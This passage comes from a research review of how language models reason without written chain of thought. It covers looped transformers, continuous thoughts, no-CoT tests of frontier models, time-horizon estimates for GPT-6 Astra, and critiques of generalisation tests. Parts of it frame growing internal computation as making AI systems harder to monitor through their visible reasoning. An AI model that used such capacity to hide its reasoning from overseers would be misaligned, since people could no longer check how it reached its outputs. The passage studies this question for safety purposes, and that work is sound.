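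Kohli and colleagues also trained models on longer chains, adding one hop at a time. A model with eight rounds learned chains of up to 16 hops. It could answer questions of up to 24 hops, but only when it ran for more rounds than in training. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers never got beyond the lengths they had learned. Too many extra rounds did harm, which the researchers call overthinking. The right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer grew from round to round, peaked and then shrank. It shrank more slowly in a model trained with a varying number of rounds.

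In an earlier version of this experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops did well even at 80. But patching a 60-hop question showed that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In the original graph, several people could have the same boss, so chains that started with different people could merge, and after enough hops the starting point hardly mattered. The models had learned to map the last few relations to an answer. Kohli and colleagues then rebuilt the graph so that no relation leads from two entities to the same one, which prevents chains from merging. The 24-hop figure comes from this stricter version.

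Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoLoop* that looping alone can leave most of the second-hop problem unsolved. They built two graphs, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts, that shared relations but no entities. They trained a plain looped transformer with two rounds on every fact from both graphs, but on two-hop questions from only the first. The model then correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first graph and 8.3% of questions about the second.

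Half of the facts are unused here, compared with 5% in Kohli and colleagues' graph. No entity in the second graph serves as a bridge in training. The share of used facts also mattered in the ordinary transformers that Ye and colleagues trained.

Fu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the state between the two rounds. The right bridge entity had a probability of almost 1 in both graphs, so the first lookup had worked. But the state pointed in a rather different direction from the entity's embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer when the entity appears as a token. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.33 for the first graph and 0.27 for the second. The layers had learned to look up facts from clean embeddings, but in the second round they had to use this much noisier state.

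A simple repair confirmed this. Without any retraining, they mixed the state with the embedding of the entity it favoured most:

new state = (1 − α) × state + α × embedding

Accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9% when α was 0.1. When α was about 0.5, accuracy was close to 100% on both graphs. The model had both facts and could use them in order, but it lacked only a usable form of the bridge, as Shi found in pretrained models after fine-tuning.

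DiscoLoop builds this repair into the architecture. After each round except the last, it averages all token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each token at that point, and adds the result to the hidden state. This in effect feeds the model's provisional output back into it, which is part of what written reasoning does. DiscoLoop was nearly perfect on both graphs. On three-hop questions, it reached about 65% on the second graph, where the plain looped model stayed near zero.

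The benefit for ordinary language models is less clear. Fu and colleagues trained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text and mathematics. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for a plain looped model. The gain is small, and none of these benchmarks separately tests whether a model can combine stored facts.

### Why the results differ

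Some of the disagreement comes from how the models were trained. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut and small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. Without continuous thoughts, the pretrained models lost at most one percentage point of accuracy, while a four-layer model trained from scratch fell from 96.2% to 16.0% and an eight-layer one from 95.2% to 53.0%. In the pretrained models, the final answer already dominated at the first thought. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model finds the answer in one pass and then copies it from thought to thought.

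Pretrained models may not need a shortcut to solve ProsQA without their continuous thoughts, because twelve or more layers may be enough to search a small graph in one pass. Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave this possibility open. But the imbalance in ProsQA's graphs gives the models another way to raise their scores, and none of the studies that removed thoughts from pretrained models controlled for it. If the small models' task still offers two candidates, as ProsQA does, guessing would score 50%, so their collapse to 16% suggests that removing the thoughts also disrupts the model's output.

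Training on written solutions may make the thoughts easier to ignore. Coconut's training stages remove the written steps one by one, and a pretrained network can learn to do those steps in its ordinary layers. Cheng and Zhang trained their latent models without written steps, and their bottleneck model could reach the answer only through its thoughts. But leaving out the written solutions isn't enough by itself. Hao and colleagues trained pretrained GPT-2 without them, and it scored 76.1% on ProsQA, no better than a model without thoughts. Cheng and Zhang started from random weights and used a smaller network, and nobody has worked out which of these differences matters.

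Continuous thoughts probably look so bad on HotpotQA and so good on graph search because the shortcut in the HotpotQA training set was more reliable than the one in the graphs. In HotpotQA, the passage was about the right answer in every training example, so a model that followed it had almost nothing left to learn. In the graphs, the number of incoming links only tends to indicate the right answer. A model that relied on it would keep making errors, and training would keep rewarding any step towards a real search. An informative test would plant shortcuts of varying reliability and train a CoT model, a Coconut model and a looped model on the same data. Cheng and Zhang left looped transformers out of their comparison, so it is still unknown whether those models would learn the same search.

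## Frontier models made to answer at once, 2025 to 2026

Outside researchers can't retrain a frontier model on a graph of invented people, and they can't inspect the hidden states of most such models. They can still make a model answer at once and see which questions it gets right. A score doesn't directly show which method the model used, but the pattern of right and wrong answers can rule some methods out.

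### Keeping written reasoning out of the test

Most frontier models now reason in text by default, often in a passage hidden from the user. To prevent this, testers tell the model to reply with only the answer. One tester of OpenAI's models told them not to "reason, deliberate, or work anything out" and to give the final answer in the first token. Testers often add ten or twenty sample questions with immediate answers to show the model the format. OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, and testers check that the number is zero.

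Google's Gemini 3 Pro was harder to test because users can't switch its reasoning off. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote the opening of each reply, limited the rest to 20 tokens, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The model could still have reasoned in text that OpenRouter, the service that relayed the requests, failed to pass on. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt puts the chance that something like this greatly inflated Gemini's scores at slightly under 10%. Gemini did little or no better than chance on four-hop questions, which would be surprising if it were writing out its steps in hidden text.

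### Competition mathematics and filler tokens

Greenblatt began with mathematics in December 2025, and first had to deal with contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers are in the training data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on well-known competition problems without CoT, and it did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that works problems out should do worse on hard ones, so Greenblatt took this as a sign that the model had memorised answers.

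Greenblatt then collected 907 problems from less familiar sources. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and about 250 from Hungarian high school contests. Most of the 907 probably appear somewhere in the training text, but usually not beside their answers. On this set, accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder. Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it answered at once and 91% with written reasoning.

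The next experiment added filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens placed between the problem and the answer. Counting from 1 to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Three hundred words of dummy Latin also gave 51%, and rows of dots gave 50%. Repeating the problem several times worked just as well.

The model computes hidden states for the filler numbers from 1 to 300, and later tokens can attend to those states. This lets the model do more computation in parallel, though without more depth, even though the numbers contain no hint about the problem.

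One reader suggested that the filler might help only by signalling that people expect a right answer. Greenblatt found that changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, while adding filler did. Plain recall doesn't easily explain the effect, since a model that has memorised an answer shouldn't need 300 more tokens to produce it. The effect could be specific to arithmetic, though, because the problems involve a lot of calculation and Greenblatt's results don't show whether filler helps with any other part of them.

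The gain is also modest. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a good high school competitor. By those estimates, filler or repetition let the stronger models solve problems that would take the competitor about 1.3 times as long. Models from before 2024 got no benefit from filler unless researchers had trained them to use it.

### Two and three facts in a row

In January 2026, Greenblatt turned to questions that chain real facts together. In a typical two-hop question, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. That atomic number, 43, is the bridge between the two facts. Other questions make equally arbitrary links, such as between a writer's age at death and the order in which US states joined the union.

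Greenblatt also tried to keep models from scoring well by guessing. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The dataset also avoids trivial hops. "The 17th US president", for instance, occurs so often beside "Andrew Johnson" that a model can treat the phrase as another name for him.

| Accuracy without CoT | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
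|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones correctly. Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, and Greenblatt suspects this is because Opus 4.5 is a smaller model, as it costs a third as much to use.

Gemini's scores are a real improvement on 2024, when the best models in the SOCRATES tests could chain facts through a year only 6% or 7% of the time. Like years, most of Greenblatt's bridges are numbers. Yang and colleagues searched training text for names that occurred together, whereas Greenblatt relied on the design of the questions to exclude direct links, so a few may remain. They can hardly explain a score of 60%, because a model would need to learn a separate association for each of a great many arbitrary pairs.

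Performance depends heavily on which facts the question uses. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% on a subset of questions with better-known facts. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because it is unusually good at recalling who won which award.

Greenblatt also tested chaining separately from recall by putting tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so that each hop only required finding the matching entry. With repetition, Opus 4.5 made no errors on two or three hops and got more than 75% of the four-hop questions right. So it can follow three steps internally, but it does much worse when it must recall each fact from its weights, as did the small transformers trained on artificial graphs.

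Another pair of tests suggests that models can have trouble when they must use a sum to look up another fact. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling with questions such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right 128 times out of 128. But Opus 4.5 was wrong every time on Gao's harder question: which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube?

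Greenblatt built larger sets of both kinds. Opus 4.5 scored 86% on sums of two recalled numbers, but 7% when it had to convert the sum into the name of an element. Gemini scored 89% and 36%. The slight differences between the facts in the two sets can't explain such a large drop, and Opus can recall almost all the facts individually. It can evidently output a sum yet fail to use that sum for one more lookup. In Merin's experiments, a much smaller model did its arithmetic in roughly the last third of its layers. If Opus does something similar, too few layers may remain after it computes the sum to look up the element.

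Gemini had to recall six numbers, such as ages at death and sizes of state legislatures, and add them. Its answer was within 10 of the correct total about 75% of the time, although the median total was 288. Popular guesses wouldn't be that close. The errors look more like those of a model that retrieves the numbers and adds their approximate sizes in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does in one of its two paths for 36 + 59. Gemini's totals also tended to be too low, and Greenblatt wonders whether it sometimes skips a number.

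### Measuring by human time

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, because 50% on one may be harder to achieve than 90% on another. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Cairns Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026), also known as Think Fast, puts scores on one scale by using the time people need for the same tasks. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and several other areas.

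For some questions they had records of how long people took, and for others they ran small trials. They had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest from examples. For each model, they then fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate, which one can write as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ˢ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. That value *h* is the model's no-CoT time horizon.

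GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, though anything from 167 to 691 days fits the data. Models allowed to write out their reasoning have improved about twice as fast on software tasks, according to earlier measurements by the evaluation organisation METR. Ward and colleagues attribute most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

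They also tried a measure that doesn't involve people. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in text, attempted each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5's horizon on this scale was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. This trend is similar to the one based on human time, so errors in the estimates of human time probably don't affect the trend much.

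Neither measure counts the steps a model performs. A long calculation may take a person several minutes because people do one operation at a time, while a network can do many at once. Conversely, models can fail at tasks most people would find easy. When one user asked GPT-5.5 to count down without CoT and replace every multiple of 7 with a certain word, it couldn't do so reliably even below 100. Some of the benchmarks also test recall of facts, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may retrieve in one step a fact that takes a person minutes to work out.

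### GPT-6 Astra and the missing long tasks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and researchers ran it on 37 of the benchmarks. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. These high scores made the measurement unusable, because fitting a curve requires tasks that the model fails.

The curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with one-token answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but it was nearly flat, with *s* at 0.28. It puts Astra's success rate at 80% on tasks that take a person one minute and 20% on tasks that take a person 375 hours. The 20% figure is unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks to constrain that end of the curve well.

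The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon dropped to 19 minutes. How far it drops depends on how many imaginary benchmarks one adds:

| Imaginary benchmarks, starting at 2 hours | Median estimate of the horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
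| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

They settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. They defended the assumption by pointing out that Astra already does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes, so it would surely fail at longer puzzles of the same kind. One critic replied that Astra might well solve half of some other set of tasks lasting two to four hours, and that its success doesn't follow an S-shaped curve. The critic concluded only that Astra's horizon, if it has one, is probably above 8 minutes.

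The critic has the stronger argument. The lower end of Astra's interval stays between 6 and 13 minutes under every assumption the researchers tried, so Astra probably improves on GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, though GPT-5.5's wide interval overlaps Astra's. The upper end comes almost entirely from the imaginary failures. When the researchers instead dropped the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, they got 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it ignores Astra's best results.

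On the suite's competition mathematics problems alone, Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41 minutes. This figure is cleaner because it involves no imaginary tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made a separate estimate in the testing behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

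### An uneven profile

An average over benchmarks hides how differently Astra does on different kinds of problem. Among the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, its horizon ranges from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. The raw scores vary just as much:

| Accuracy without CoT | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Inferring a rule from coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
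| A harder version (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups. The information for these lookups was presumably in the prompt, because Astra does much worse on shorter chains of facts that it has to remember. A network could do ten lookups one at a time, or in four rounds by repeatedly combining them in pairs. Both methods are exact, so either should give a perfect score, and nobody outside OpenAI has looked inside Astra to see which it uses.

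Scores on Sudoku and KenKen hardly improved by comparison. KenKen is a similar puzzle in which groups of numbers must also add up or multiply to given totals. People usually solve both by a long series of deductions, each depending on earlier ones, and sometimes by trying a number and going back. The low scores suggest that the models have too few layers, more than that they rely on a shortcut. Chess puzzles can also require search, yet Astra's score on them more than doubled. Strong players recognise many winning moves at sight, and a model trained on many games could learn to do the same, so a correct move is weak evidence that the model looked ahead.

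With 500 filler tokens, Astra still gained 12 percentage points on competition mathematics, about twice what Opus 4.5 had gained from 300 on what appear to be the same problems. At least some of Astra's remaining errors must therefore come from too little room to compute, rather than from not knowing how to solve the problem. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the gain was at most 4 points. On one test of strategic reasoning, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points, and nobody has explained why.

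### Questions that nobody had asked before

When the first results for Astra appeared, one researcher suspected that OpenAI might have trained it on the test problems, because a jump from 3 minutes to about 30 seemed too big for a model whose serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The researcher wrote 24 new prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and gave each to Astra and to OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. Neither model used any reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

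The most useful of these questions comes in four lengths. To answer the shortest, a model has to find the inventor who gave Belgrade's international airport its name, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it:

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
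| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, for the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, for Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The questions were new, so contamination can't explain these results. A single surface cue can't explain them either. All four versions of the question mention an airport named after an inventor. Few capitals have one, so a model could guess the airport from that phrase alone and skip the Danube, but it would then do equally well on every version. Astra did much worse when it had to start from Einstein, so it must be using the earlier part of the question at least some of the time, and that part gets harder to use as it gets longer.

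The percentages are rough because the researcher asked the first and last versions only 20 times each and the middle two 50 times each. The difference between 62% and 70% could easily be chance. All four versions also have the same final answer, and repeating one question doesn't show how Astra would do on others. Leaving out the city, as Yang and colleagues did with the people in their questions, would have been a useful control because it would show how often Astra names the right element from the cue alone.

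Another question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew a certain country's national drink. It identifies the country only by its flag, a red disc on white. Astra was right every time and Sol 5% of the time. Astra isn't just naming a famous physicist, since the obvious guess, Einstein, is wrong, but it may not need the flag. Few grains are common in brewing, so a model could find the answer by trying rice and barley, without identifying Japan. The number of reasoning hops in a question is therefore only an upper limit on the steps a model needed.

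Astra and Sol both failed every time on a short coded message in which each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them, although the prompt included a decoded example. The researcher puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. People who know the facts could answer such questions in under two minutes, so Astra's 24-minute horizon in competition mathematics clearly doesn't carry over to these questions.

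New questions about airports don't rule out contamination of the mathematics problems. The best evidence against it is that Astra's accuracy on those problems falls as the time people need to solve them rises. Greenblatt's test for memorised answers was whether this relationship disappeared. Some contamination could still have raised the score without removing the relationship.

### Why Astra improved

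OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before the later stage of reinforcement learning. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

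If a model gives each actual next token a probability of one quarter, its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that lower perplexity in the pretrained model improves its reasoning without CoT, as do some architectural changes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without CoT.

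A plausible reason is that much ordinary text states a conclusion without the working, so a model that can derive the conclusion internally can predict it better. Models that predict text better also recall obscure facts more reliably, and multi-hop questions need such facts. But perplexity only summarises how well a model predicts text and does not identify a mechanism. The researcher who wrote the new questions objects that "more intelligent" explains nothing here, because something specific has to let Astra retrieve and combine more facts in a row.

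That researcher suggests looping as a possible explanation. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, meaning that it runs the same layers more than once. Looping could help without much extra depth, because the model can retrieve facts stored in its early layers on a later pass. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, a looped model succeeded where an ordinary model of the same depth failed.

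Astra's scores fit this fairly well. It improved greatly on chains of facts, which looping should help with, and little on Sudoku, which probably needs far more steps than doubling the depth can provide. But looping wouldn't obviously account for all the gains, and Fu and colleagues found that a plain looped model can still fail on most second hops. Scores were also rising before Astra. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy was already about six times GPT-4's.

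Both explanations could be true, since an architecture that predicts text better will also lower perplexity. Separating them would require comparing a looped and an ordinary model with the same perplexity and total depth on chains of facts that both models know. If the looped model did much better, its advantage would have to come from something perplexity doesn't measure, most likely being able to reuse the same stored facts.

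## What the tests of generalisation can and cannot show

Outside OpenAI, the only evidence that Astra reasons internally is its test scores. Researchers who train their own small models can also leave chosen facts out of training, plant a misleading cue or replace a value inside the network. The conclusions each of these tests can support depend on what the researchers changed.

| Test | Shortcut it can expose | What a pass shows | What a failure leaves open |
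|---|---|---|---|
| Longer problems | Patterns that fit only the training lengths | The method works beyond those lengths | Whether the method is unsound or the model ran out of layers |
| Shuffled premises | Assuming that each step uses the result of the line before | The model can find the order of the steps, or its method doesn't need it | Whether the model can't do the steps or can't put them in order |
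| Broken surface pattern, such as a subtracted variable | A rule that works only while the pattern holds | The model doesn't depend on that pattern | Whether the model uses the rule or finds the changed problems harder |
| Filtered co-occurrence | A direct link from the head entity to the answer | The model can answer without that link, if the filter caught every case | Whether the model can't combine facts or the remaining facts are too obscure |
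| Facts held out from one role | Memorised combinations of facts | The model can use a fact in a role it never had in training | Whether the model lacks the method or only a usable copy of the fact |
| Planted cue | Reliance on that cue | The model resists a cue of that reliability | Whether the model would use such cues after ordinary training |
| Newly written questions | Memorised answers to published questions | Contamination doesn't explain the score | Whether the model lacked facts, layers or a sound method |
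| Internal intervention | An answer that doesn't depend on the intermediate value | The answer depends on the value that the researchers replaced | Whether the model ignores the value or keeps another copy |

It also matters whether researchers change the test problems or the training problems. Pan and colleagues cite the arithmetic study by Lin and colleagues as a case where a shortcut works on fixed templates but accuracy collapses when the equations are in random order. This combines results from two different models. The model trained on ordered equations computed each step, and nobody has reported how it does on shuffled ones. The model that seemed to use a shortcut, chaining numbers together, was trained on shuffled equations, and the order of the test equations made little difference to it. The study therefore shows that small models learn poorly from shuffled equations, but not that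 shuffling a familiar problem makes them fail.

Filtering a dataset to remove a shortcut can also change the dataset in other ways. Most questions in the dataset that Yang and colleagues filtered for co-occurrence are about who won a prize in the year a particular person was born.

### What one low score can rule out

Lin and colleagues' model solved 92% of five-step problems with no subtracted variable, but 20% of those with one subtracted variable, as in the step b = 3 − a. They argue that a model working step by step would do almost equally well on both kinds of problem.

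Suppose the model does work step by step, each step has the same chance *p* of success, and one wrong step spoils the answer. Then

*p*⁵ = 0.92, so *p* = 0.92^(1/5) ≈ 0.983

Each step succeeds about 98% of the time. If subtracting a variable were as reliable as the other steps, the model should also solve about 92% of the problems that require it. Lin and colleagues tested 100 problems of each kind, so the model should have solved about 92 of these, give or take three. It solved 20, so subtracting a variable cannot be as reliable as the other steps.

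Now give the step that subtracts a variable its own chance of success, *q*:

*p*⁴ × *q* = 0.20, so *q* = 0.20 / 0.935 ≈ 0.21

This model also works step by step, but it usually gets the sign wrong. With two subtracted variables, it should score 0.983³ × 0.21² ≈ 0.04, which matches the observed score. With three or four, it should almost always fail, and the observed scores of 0.05 and 0.03 are close to the 0.04 expected from guessing among 23 values. Pure chaining of numbers fits less well, because it predicts about 0.04 with one subtracted variable instead of 0.20. The five-step scores therefore don't rule out a model that follows the steps but usually gets signs wrong.

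On shorter problems with one subtracted variable, the model scored 0.83 at three steps and 0.33 at four, though it made no errors at those lengths when no variable was subtracted. A fixed difficulty doesn't fit, because *q* would have to fall from 0.83 to 0.33 to 0.21 as problems get longer. The difficulty may instead grow with the number of equations the model has to put in order before it can tell which numbers change sign.

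Lin and colleagues also trained a larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and concluded that it has the same weakness. Its scores on five-step problems in random order look quite different:

| Subtracted variables | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Predicted, if each one lowers accuracy by a tenth | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

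A model that follows the steps but mishandles one subtracted variable in ten would get roughly these scores. A constant error rate fits less well when the equations are in forward order, where accuracy is 0.98 with one subtracted variable and 0.40 with four. Problems with four are also very rare in the training data. Still, accuracy falls with each additional variable in both models, but only the smaller model's decline looks at all like chaining.

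### Other explanations for a failure or a pass

If written reasoning fixes a failure, too few layers may have caused it. But this is a poor test of whether layers were the problem, because writing out the steps removes several obstacles at once. When a model writes an intermediate result such as "1984", it can use all its layers again for the next step, and it also has the year in a form it can easily use. If it then answers correctly, it had stored the facts and could combine them in some way, but its failure without written reasoning could have come from too few layers or from the form the year was in.

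Researchers usually check for missing facts by asking for each fact separately. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because the small transformers trained on artificial graphs could state every fact individually but still lacked a copy of some facts in the layers that perform the second lookup.

Contamination mostly makes a passing result less trustworthy. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that closed models may have trained on artificial arithmetic like theirs, which would inflate the scores. Contamination can also exaggerate a failure. If memorised answers raise the score on familiar problems, the drop on new ones looks like poor generalisation even when the score on the new problems accurately reflects the model's ability.

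Telling a model to answer at once can bias a test, because some replies may include working anyway. Lin and colleagues told some models to begin their replies with "s = xx" and scored only the replies without working. If a model is more likely to write out its working when a problem is hard, the remaining replies come disproportionately from easier problems. A fair comparison has to report how many replies the researchers dropped from each group.

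A model may pass the new test by using a second shortcut. This is the hardest of these problems to rule out, because researchers can only check for shortcuts they have thought of. For example, Kohli and colleagues' looped models seemed to handle chains twice as long as those in training, but patching showed that they relied mainly on the last few relations.

Interventions can also mislead, especially when they have no effect. They have to target a value that the answer depends on. Zhang and colleagues, who planted cues in the training data for continuous thoughts, also gave models harmful requests and shifted their hidden states away from a direction that marks a request as malicious. In Llama 3 8B, this had the intended effect on the reply in 50% of cases when they shifted the CoT tokens and in 5% when they shifted the continuous thoughts. They conclude that the thoughts lack information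 critical to reasoning. But the model had learned to use its thoughts on logic puzzles, and whether a request is malicious isn't an intermediate result in a logic puzzle.

### Written reasoning fails some of these tests too

If models also fail on unfamiliar problems when they write out their steps, their failures without written steps are weaker evidence that implicit reasoning in particular relies on shortcuts.

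In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from random weights to transform strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models write the result of the first operation before that of the second.

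The models got everything right on combinations of operations they had seen in training. When trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested on the fourth, they gave the right answer 0.01% of the time. After training on four-letter strings, they also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to reach four. Training on one number of steps didn't generalise to other numbers of steps, and stray tokens in the question lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning can be a "mirage", a pattern from the training data that looks like inference.

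The result for the fourth pair is less damning than it sounds. If the operations are A and B, and the training pairs are AA, AB and BA, then A always follows B in training, so a model can ignore the second instruction after B without making a training error. On the test pair BB, such a model would write the first step correctly and then apply A instead of B. That matches the results, since the written step was right 100% of the time and the answer almost never. This is a shortcut, but training on only three pairs makes it very easy to learn. In other tests, training left out one of the operations entirely, so the models could not have learned what it did.

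Another result shows why researchers should check the written steps as well as the answer. Models trained only on AB and tested on BA gave the right answer every time, which would count as perfect generalisation if only answers were scored, but the written step was always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model can carry out AB instead of BA and still be right.

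Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*)

where *B* is the largest possible loss, *n* is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If all the test problems are of a kind absent from training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore allows a model to fail on new problems but doesn't predict that it will. Nothing in it is specific to written reasoning either.

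The blogger Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, argues that the paper's task is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or backtrack after a mistake. Goedecke also argues that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support claims about large ones, and criticises the paper for not comparing the models with people, who also do worse on unfamiliar problems.

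The objection about size is now much weaker, because Zhao and colleagues report similar results for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning. The point about computation is a fair criticism of the paper's title, but it matters less for a comparison with implicit reasoning, since most tests of implicit reasoning also use fixed procedures. Poor human performance wouldn't make the models' method more reliable, though it might make their failures less surprising.

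Zhao and colleagues also found that the models could handle the new combination when examples of it made up only around 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. They take this as further evidence that CoT depends on familiar patterns. It also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

#### The same problems with and without CoT

None of this shows how implicit reasoning would have done on the same problems. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) compared written and implicit reasoning by training one version of Qwen3-4B to write out the steps and another to answer at once. The problems used five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing, rotating and removing duplicates, and both versions trained on problems with three steps.

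The table also shows the score each model would get on longer problems if its success rate per step stayed the same as on three-step problems, calculated as in the arithmetic example.

| Accuracy | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CoT | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| With CoT, predicted | – | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Without CoT | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
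| Without CoT, predicted | – | 63.1% | 52.5% | 43.7% |

Both models do worse on long problems than they would if every step were equally reliable, so the CoT model also has a generalisation problem. But its problem is much smaller, since at nine steps it solves about four in five problems, while the model without written reasoning solves about one in twenty.

Liang and colleagues attribute the failure without CoT to "overfitting to spurious correlations", but they don't identify any such correlation. Results from another of their training sets suggest a different explanation. That set combined 500 five-step problems with 833 three-step ones, about half as many three-step problems as the first set had. Without CoT, the model trained on it scored 26.6% at five steps, slightly below the 30.2% of the model that had never seen a five-step problem. It also did much worse at three steps, scoring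 51.0%. If a model can't learn five-step problems from examples of them, its failure at that length isn't only a failure to generalise. It may need more layers or, like the small models trained on artificial graphs, far more data. The CoT model also learns more from each example, because it sees the right result of every step.

A further experiment removed one operation from all multi-step training problems but kept it in the single-step ones. When that operation was string reversal, the model with CoT still scored 87.1% on nine-step problems, compared with 5.5% for the model without CoT.

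The training here differed in an important way from that in Zhao and colleagues' study, which appeared to find the opposite. Liang and colleagues prove that if training covers the steps of a long problem in the form in which they will arise, the error on the whole problem is at most proportional to the sum of the errors on its steps. Their written format makes such coverage likely because every line repeats the current string and the remaining operations. When they removed that information, average accuracy at seven steps fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. So written reasoning generalises well partly because the chosen format makes each step of a long problem look like a familiar short problem.

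#### When the written steps are still too hard

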